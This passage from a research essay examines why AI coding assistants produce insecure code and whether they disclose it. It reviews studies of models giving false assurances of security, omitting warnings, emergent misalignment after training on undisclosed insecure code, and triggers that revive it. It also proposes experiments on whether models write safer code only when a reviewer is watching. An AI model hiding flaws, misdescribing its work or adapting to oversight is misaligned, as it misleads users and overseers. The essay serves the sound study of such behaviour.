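A model may also infer a requester's expertise from the way they write. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models wrote vulnerable code steadily more often as requests became less clear, complete and consistent. This held in Python, Java, C and C++. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to correct its own work, reduced the effect.

People who can't program probably write more vague requests, so they may well receive less secure code than experts do. The reason is less clear, because there are three possible explanations. A vague request leaves out information that the model needs. It also resembles the text around careless code, so a model that imitates its training data would respond with careless code. And its author is less likely to check the result, so a model that aims at approval could get it with insecure code.

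*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* used requests imitating those of non-experts but had no expert versions for comparison. None of these studies sent a model the same request from someone who can read code and from someone who cannot.

### Comments that admit a flaw

A model that writes flawed code can still serve its requester by telling them about the flaws. Its failure to disclose a flaw is evidence of what it aims at only if it could have recognised the flaw. Sun and colleagues found that agents often recognised security flaws in their own code when asked to review it.

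The rival explanations predict different patterns of warnings. A model with an interest target would warn about any flaw it recognised and left in. A model with an instruction target would warn only if the request called for it. A model that aimed at approval would usually stay silent, because a warning gives the requester a reason to reject the work, but it might warn if its graders had rewarded frankness. An imitating model would warn where human programmers do, for instance when taking a shortcut in a tutorial.

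In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) gave 81 requests for Python code to each of seven tools, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3. Depending on the tool, they found at least one vulnerability in 73% to 90% of the programs. Sometimes the model disclosed the problem in a code comment, such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" The paper quotes such comments but does not count them, so its results don't show how often models disclose their own flaws.

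Many of the findings involved Flask, a Python framework for building websites. Flask's debug mode gives programmers a console in the browser for tracing errors, but on a public website an attacker can use that console to run their own code. Debug mode accounted for about 260 of the study's 995 vulnerabilities, and some programs that turned it on had a comment beside it saying to turn it off for production.

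The comment is a useful warning for a programmer who reads the file, but the clinic's owner has no reason to open it, so the flaw stays hidden from her. A warning in the message that comes with the code would be much more likely to reach her.

The comment is also odd evidence about what the model aims at. A model that aimed to serve its requester would have written the safe version, which differs by one word, `False` instead of `True`. Morkonda and colleagues recommend that version, with a comment explaining how to turn debug mode on. A model that aimed to hide the flaw would not have pointed it out. Imitation is the simplest explanation, because tutorials for beginners commonly turn debug mode on and tell readers to turn it off later. A tool's developer can evidently prevent the flaw, since Amazon's CodeWhisperer never turned debug mode on.

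### Silence on request and false assurances

Users sometimes ask for only code, often because another program will run the answer directly. This rules out the most natural place for a warning, the explanation around the code, so a model that doesn't mention a flaw may only be following instructions. The model could still put a warning in a code comment, but if it interpreted the instruction strictly, it would leave out comments too.

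Researchers can also lose a model's warnings when they process its responses. Gupta and colleagues, for example, used a script that extracted the code from each response and dropped the surrounding text before they measured security. This is reasonable for measuring how secure the code is, but it means a benchmark's results can include a flaw without showing whether the model disclosed it.

Falsely describing flawed code as secure is worse for the requester than not mentioning the flaws. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to write payment code in PHP for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly into the code and handled the user's data unsafely, yet described the code as following "PayPal's best practices" and providing a "secure foundation".

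This seems consistent with a model that aims to get its work accepted, but the code wasn't valid PHP. The institution would have discovered the error as soon as it tried to run the program, so a model that was good at winning approval would have avoided that error first. CrowdStrike chose the example and doesn't report how often false assurances occur, so the example may not be typical.

### Flaws in code that users paste in

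Users also give models insecure code, though they may want help with something else. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would mention the danger. They took 300 questions containing vulnerable code from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. In half of the questions, someone on the site had already pointed out the vulnerability.

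The models warned about security flaws in only 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. In one question, a programmer's script visited a list of web addresses, and an unwanted `%0A`, the code for a line break, appeared at the end of each one. All three models correctly explained that the script was including the line break and showed how to remove it. None mentioned that the script also contained `verify=False`, which turns off the check of a website's identity, so an attacker on the same network could have impersonated any site on the list.

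When the models gave a warning, it usually covered the cause of the flaw, how it could be exploited and how to fix it in more detail than the human answers on Stack Overflow. The models were better at detecting exposed private information and unchecked input than flaws that let an outsider choose which file a program opens.

Sajadi and colleagues also added a short phrase such as "Address security vulnerabilities" to 50 of the questions, and this helped to some extent. The models could recognise some flaws when asked to look, so their earlier failure to mention those flaws must have come from the lack of a request. The researchers also built a tool that adds a scanner's findings to the question, and report that it led to significantly safer answers. This suggests the models had not noticed some of the other flaws.

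So a low rate of warnings counts against a strong interest target in these models, though only for the flaws they could recognise. It does little to distinguish the instruction target from the approval target, because a model that answered only the question would leave out the warning, and so would one that avoided criticising its user's work. A user may also have deliberately disabled a safety check while testing, and would then gain nothing from a warning. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may warn more often.

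Volunteered warnings matter because users rarely ask about security, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues found. But a warning is only useful if it identifies the problem. In a preliminary study of 102 security conversations between programmers and ChatGPT, Sajadi and colleagues found that 54 contained only broad remarks, with no details of how to act on them.

A model could attach a broad remark to anything it writes. If it added "remember to review security before release" to 30% of all its programs, it would appear to disclose 30% of its flaws without having noticed any. A better measure is

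*D* = *P*(warning | flawed code) − *P*(warning | safe code),

which is zero for a model that gives the same warnings regardless of the code. A model with a high *D* would be telling its requester something about the program they are about to use.

### Training on flaws that nobody disclosed

Other researchers have deliberately trained models to deliver insecure code without a warning. In the original experiment, published in 2025, Betley and colleagues gave a finished model extra training on examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so (as described in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

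The trained model misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader bad behaviour.

Models trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes did not show the broader misbehaviour in the original tests. The assistant wrote insecure code in both cases, so the insecurity alone can't explain the difference. The effect of training depended on whether the flaw served a user who had asked for it or harmed one who didn't know about it.

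Dubiński and colleagues found that this contrast is less sharp than it first appeared. When they trained GPT-4.1 on the educational examples, it misbehaved if the test questions included cues from the training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The user's request had confined the broader effect to conversations that resembled the training, rather than preventing it.

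The same thing happened when they diluted the insecure code with harmless conversations. They asked the trained models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string, which made the conversation look a little like the coding examples.

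| Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Python format, after training with 20% insecure code | Python format, after training with 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The figures for ordinary questions hold for every mixture with up to 90% insecure code. Anyone who used only those questions would have concluded that the models almost always behaved well. In the Python format, the models still sometimes misbehaved when insecure code made up only 5% of the training examples. This misbehaviour also continued after a second round of training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations.

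The effect also appears outside programming. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When poisoned dishes made up 20% of the recipes, GPT-4o behaved normally if a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned if the user was bored on a fishing trip.

### What this means for deployed assistants

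These results make CrowdStrike's explanation for DeepSeek-R1 more plausible, because they show that a harmless-looking phrase can trigger bad behaviour that training has left in a model. But CrowdStrike proposes an effect in the opposite direction, from political training to insecure code, and has no direct evidence about how DeepSeek trained the model. The experiments therefore show only that such an effect is possible.

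Flaws in an ordinary assistant's code don't show that it has learned to work against its users, even though training on undisclosed flaws can make a model misbehave broadly. In the experiment, the assistant consistently gave insecure code to someone who had asked for ordinary code. Public code contains flaws too, but they are mostly programmers' mistakes, and they appear among a great deal of sound code and security advice.

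Reinforcement learning may pose the more relevant risk, if incomplete tests repeatedly reward a model for code that fails its user. Developers already take this possibility seriously. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting when training its models. In this method, the developer tells the model in the training request that the bad behaviour is acceptable, for example that it may exploit the tests. This is meant to make the model less likely to learn that it is betraying anyone.

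Dubiński and colleagues tested the method on three sets of bad examples, including the insecure code. The method prevented misbehaviour in ordinary conversations, but instructions that resembled the added statement could bring it back, even when they had the opposite meaning. The effect was usually weaker when the model had written the training examples itself or when the examples included its reasoning, which are both closer to how companies train their models. An assistant that passes a general safety test could still behave differently when someone asks it for code.

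## What experiments would tell the explanations apart

The argument's fourth premise is that only the aim of winning approval explains why models write hidden flaws. Few studies test this premise, because most studies change something that would matter under several explanations. Asking for security, for example, should reduce flaws whether a model aims to follow instructions or to win approval.

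### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how the share of code with a flaw should change under each explanation if researchers change only one thing. Every row except the second uses a plain request. An asterisk marks a prediction that matches another in the same row.

| What changes | Approval target | Instruction target | Interest target | Imitation | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
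| The flaw is easier to notice | Fewer flaws | No change* | No change* | No change* | No change* |
| The request asks for security | Fewer flaws* | Fewer flaws* | No change* | Fewer flaws* | No change* |
| The flaw is more common in training code | More hidden flaws | More flaws* | No change* | More flaws* | No change* |
| The secure version is harder to write | More hidden flaws | No change* | More flaws* | No change* | More flaws* |
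| The model goes through preference training | Fewer visible flaws only | No change* | Fewer flaws of both kinds | No change* | No change* |

When a request doesn't mention security, a model that aims to follow instructions would fall back on its habits, which depend on how common the flaw was in its training code. A model that aims for approval would do the same when nobody will notice the flaw. It would also write more hidden flaws when the defence is hard, because attempting the defence could break the program and lose approval. We should also see more flaws with hard defences if the model aims to serve the requester's interests or if it lacks the ability to write the defence, but a model that aims to serve the requester's interests would warn them. If the model is imitating its training text, asking for security should make its code somewhat safer, because text that mentions security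 tends to come before safer code.

If a model aims at approval, it should write fewer flaws when they are easier to notice. The other explanations don't predict this, so it is most useful to vary how noticeable the flaws are. Researchers can compare different flaws or change who checks the code. Comparing flaws can reveal a habit left by training, but researchers need to change the checker to show that the model adapts to whoever judges its work.

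### Matched flaws before and after preference training

The comparison of different flaws could work as follows.

1. Collect programming tasks that come with functional tests and exploit tests.
2. Measure the visibility of each flaw to a defined group of people.
3. Measure how difficult the secure version is for the model.
4. Estimate how common the flaw is in public code of the same kind.
5. Match hidden flaws with visible ones that are about equally difficult to avoid and equally common.
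6. Test the model on every task, give it preference training, and test it again.

In the clinic's patient search, the owner would notice if the search returned other doctors' patients, but not if the code pasted the surname directly into the database query. Each flaw takes about one line of code to avoid, so the two might make a matched pair for comparison if they are also equally common.

Asking for security in general terms is a poor way to measure how difficult secure code is to write. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, all running the open-weight model Qwen3.6, on the same tasks with six levels of guidance. These are the results for five of the levels.

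| Guidance | Runs with working but vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| One-line reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles in an OWASP guide | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, restated for this kind of code | 16.7% |
| What the code for this task must check | 6.9% |

Only the last two rows differ reliably from the first. A researcher who tried just the one-line reminder would conclude that these agents couldn't avoid most of the flaws, although they avoided about three quarters of them when told what to check.

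The frequency of a flaw in public code is harder to measure, because scanners undercount flaws that are hard to detect. The best substitute may be the model's flaw rate before preference training, when it has learned mostly from existing text.

Suppose the tests give these invented rates.

| | Before preference training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws | 40% | 36% | −4 points |
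| Visible flaws | 38% | 12% | −26 points |

Statisticians call the quantity of interest a difference in differences:

(36 − 40) − (12 − 38) = −4 + 26 = 22 points.

Preference training reduced the rate of visible flaws by 22 percentage points more than the rate of hidden ones. The two rates differed by 24 points after training, but two of those points were there before it. Comparing the reductions excludes that earlier gap, along with anything that affects both rates equally, such as a general improvement in programming.

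The calculation assumes that the two rates would have changed equally if judges had noticed both kinds of flaw. This could be wrong, because programmers write more about the flaws they can see. A model may therefore know more about those flaws, and training may only have brought that knowledge out. To check, researchers could train a second copy of the model with judges who receive the results of the exploit tests. If the gap nearly disappears, it came from the first judges missing the hidden flaws.

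Preference training can make code safer when the preferences reflect security. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) trained small models on such preferences, using a method that targets the relevant parts of the code. This method beat other kinds of extra training in 15 of 16 comparisons.

If a 22-point gap disappeared with better-informed judges, that would be good evidence that training for approval leaves hidden flaws in place, but it would not show that the model represents its judges. If hidden flaws became more common, training would have favoured them, not just failed to remove them. If hidden and visible flaws fell equally, the model might have an interest target or might just have become a better programmer. If neither changed, that would suggest imitation or a capability limit.

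### How many tasks the comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks an evaluation needs. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flaw rates of 40% and 30%, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If the two groups contain separate tasks and the model tries each task once, each group needs

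*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.10² ≈ 353 tasks.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The next bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.10 is the difference to detect. With 186 tasks in each group, the number in SusVibes, the smallest difference researchers could detect at the same significance level and power is about 14 percentage points.

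A difference in differences combines four uncertain rates, so it needs more tasks than a difference between two rates to detect an effect of the same size. Detecting the 22-point effect in the example would take about 130 tasks for hidden flaws and 130 for visible ones. If visible flaws had fallen only to 24%, the effect would be 10 points and each group would need about 700 tasks. These figures treat the results before and after training as independent, but both come from the same tasks. Comparing them task by task usually reduces the number needed, as Miller explains.

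Researchers can't replace 353 independent tasks with 35 tasks run ten times each. Repeated runs show how the model does on those 35 tasks, but don't show how it does on others. They also help less when the model is more consistent. If it writes the same flaw every time, nine of the ten runs add nothing. In a more favourable case that Miller works through, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. The 350 runs would then give about as much information as 88 independent tasks. Treating related results as independent can greatly understate the margin of error. In one real benchmark with groups of related questions, Miller found that the correct margin was three times as large.

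Tasks that share a type of flaw are also related. If all 353 hidden tasks involved timing differences, the experiment would test a single hidden flaw many times. *AuraForge* (2026) is a promising source of varied tasks. Its 679 tasks cover 177 CWE types, though that averages fewer than four per type. The tasks come from real repairs, so models may remember the solutions.

Even very large tests can fail to separate similar models. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking could have been due to chance.

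### Existing before-and-after comparisons

No published experiment seems to have combined matched flaws, measured visibility and preference training. Wen and colleagues tested the same model before and after training and had people judge its programs, but they studied ordinary errors.

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) measured the security of code from six open models before and after ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and good answers. The share of secure programs rose in all six, by 3 to 10 percentage points. However, no judge chose between the model's answers during this training, and a scanner measured the code's security.

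*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) compared base models with their tuned versions when an attacker had planted comments in the surrounding code. Tuning did not raise the rate of insecure code in any pair, and in the newest pair the rate fell from 92.3% to 84.1%. A model that resists planted comments may still write flaws in ordinary work, so these results provide little evidence about the flaws an ordinary requester would receive.

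These results count against the claim that all later training makes code less secure. They don't show whether the remaining flaws were harder to see.

### Changing only who reviews the code

Researchers can test whether a model adapts to its checker by keeping the task fixed and changing only what they tell it about the review. They might say either that the clinic's owner will try the search and decide whether to use it, or that a security engineer will read the code first. A model that aims at approval should write safer code for the engineer, while a model following a habit left by training should write equally safe code for both. A model that aims at the owner's interests might even take more care for the owner, because nobody else would catch a mistake.

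This simple version has three weaknesses. Mentioning a security engineer implies that the code has to be secure, so a model that aims to follow instructions would also write safer code. The model might also take the mention as a sign that it is being tested, and a model may behave differently in a test whatever it usually aims at. Finally, programmers who mention security engineers probably write safer code than most, so a model that imitates programmers could also write safer code.

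Better wording can deal with much of this. Both versions can mention the engineer: "our security engineer will check this before release" and "our security engineer is away, so nobody will check this before release". Researchers can repeat the comparison with an explicit requirement that the code withstand attacks. If the model aims only to follow instructions, the flaw rate should be the same with or without a review once the requirement is explicit. The table shows three possible patterns, with invented flaw rates.

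| What the reviewer changes | Plain request: nobody checks | Plain request: engineer checks | Security required: nobody checks | Security required: engineer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| The reviewer acts as a hint that security is required | 40% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| The model adapts to the reviewer | 40% | 20% | 30% | 15% |

The strongest evidence that a model aims at approval would be that it writes safer code when asked but still leaves more flaws when nobody will check the code.

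It is harder to remove the risk that the model will detect the test. Researchers could put the information about reviews in the project's documentation, where an agent would normally find it. They could also announce a test of something else, such as speed, and see whether that alone makes the code safer. The model's reasoning may mention a test, but a model can also detect one without mentioning it.

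No published study appears to have varied only who the model is told will review its code and measured the code's security. Gupta and colleagues came close when they varied developers' experience, but their contest puzzles offered few opportunities for vulnerabilities.

### Why harmless edits belong in the experiment

Changing the reviewer also changes the wording of the request, and small changes in wording can affect security for no good reason. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (May 2026), Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy tested this with the CWEval tasks in five programming languages. They made 18 small random edits to each word or part of a word in the requests. Each edit replaced one letter, replaced three letters, or swapped in a similar word.

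The study tested three open models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen3-Coder, with output randomness turned off. Running the original requests three times changed the verdict in only 2 of 324 cases, so chance variation between runs can't explain most of the observed effects.

One task asked for a function to unpack an archive into a chosen folder. DeepSeek-Coder's original program checked that every file would stay inside the folder. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the prompt's sentence about return values, the model left out the check. An attacker could then prepare an archive that writes files elsewhere on the computer.

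Other edits made code safer. In a task that builds a web address from a user's ID, changing the example ID led Qwen3-Coder to add a check it had previously omitted. But on average the edits made the code less safe, and those in the middle of a request did the most harm. The results were similar when the randomness was turned back on and ten programs were collected per request.

If changing one letter can remove a security check, adding a sentence about a reviewer might also remove one for reasons unrelated to the review. The reviewer experiment therefore needs control edits that shouldn't matter, such as changing the day the engineer will check the code from Tuesday to Thursday. If changing the day moves the flaw rate by four points, a four-point change after mentioning the reviewer can't be attributed to the review. The control statements should be about as long as the statement about the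 reviewer and appear in the same place.

Current frontier models may be more stable than the ones in this study. Qwen3-Coder was the most stable of the three main models, but a model with 3 billion parameters was more stable than one with 120 billion, so size alone doesn't make a model stable. Sternfeld and colleagues could also partly predict from a model's activations whether its code would be secure. They suggest making the same measurement before and after later training to see which vulnerabilities it adds or removes.

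### Rewarding some security tests and measuring other flaws

In another experiment, researchers would reward a model during training for passing hidden security tests that cover only some types of flaw, then measure how often its code contains the other types. A second copy of the model would train on the same tasks with only functional tests, to show how much of any improvement comes from better programming.

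Suppose that, compared with this second copy, the rate of tested flaws falls from 40% to 10% and the rate of untested flaws from 40% to 31%. The transfer is then

(40 − 31) / (40 − 10) = 0.3.

A transfer near zero would mean that the model learned little beyond the defences that earned rewards, which would fit an approval target or a habit shaped by the grader. A transfer near one would mean that it learned something general, which could be concern for the requester's interests, skill at looking for dangers, or an expectation that graders test for security. Telling the trained model that nobody will check its code would help separate that expectation from the other two.

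Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, came closest to running this experiment. They first trained Qwen 3.5 35B on examples that included planning for security and writing security tests. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.5 for passing only the functional tests and 1 for also passing the security tests. Finally, they tested the model on tasks whose CWE numbers had not appeared in training. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

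| Stage | SusVibes (78 tasks): working | SusVibes: working and secure | BaxBench (140 tasks): working | BaxBench: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16 | 6 | 44 | 15 |
| After training on examples | 24 | 10 | 47 | 19 |
| After rewards as well | 26 | 12 | 55 | 25 |

The rewards added two secure solutions on SusVibes and six on BaxBench, partly because the model wrote more working code. The secure share of working code rose from 42% to 46% on SusVibes and from 40% to 45% on BaxBench. This hints at transfer, but the numbers are small and the earlier examples had already taught the model to look for dangers. A flaw with a new CWE number may also not be a new kind of problem. Wang and colleagues point out that unsafe file uploads, one of the new flaws, resemble path traversal, which the model had already seen.

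Studies that train models on examples, without rewards, differ on how well security training transfers to flaws it didn't cover. In *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, extra security training raised the share of secure programs to about 90% for the flaws it covered. For other flaws, the share fell by four percentage points in one model, hardly changed in two and rose by about ten points in another. *DeepGuard* (2026) reports better transfer to four types of flaw excluded from training, but tested them in only 12 scenarios.

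*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger transfer after training a model on reasoning that listed the possible weaknesses in each task. Training on injection flaws made code safer against memory flaws, and vice versa. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives the gain on memory flaws as 9.9 points in one place and 8.9 in another. Its table also reports that 73.3% of all programs were both working and secure but that only 51.3% of the working ones were secure, which is impossible because the first percentage cannot exceed the second.

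The reasoning in that study came from a stronger model. When the researchers told that model which weakness each task involved, training on its reasoning helped much less. The examples no longer showed how to search for a danger. Transfer may therefore depend on whether training teaches a model to search for dangers or only to defend against them. A high score could reflect a better method of searching without any change in what the model aims at.

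Guo and colleagues tested transfer without any training. Agents that had written vulnerable code repaired the flaw 86% of the time after seeing the security tests fail. In a new conversation, these agents wrote the same type of flaw in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the failure. The similar rates are unsurprising because the agents had saved no record of the repair.

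The results within a single conversation are more informative. Right after the repair, the flaw rate on close variants of the task fell from 36.7% to 13.9%. On different tasks with the same type of flaw, it was 20.0%, compared with 18.3% for agents that had not failed earlier. By then the agents had seen that their code had to pass security tests, so a model that adapted to its grader should have been more careful on all the later tasks. The lack of improvement on different tasks is evidence that Qwen3.6 was not aiming at approval in this way, unless it was trying to avoid the flaw and failed to recognise it in a new setting.
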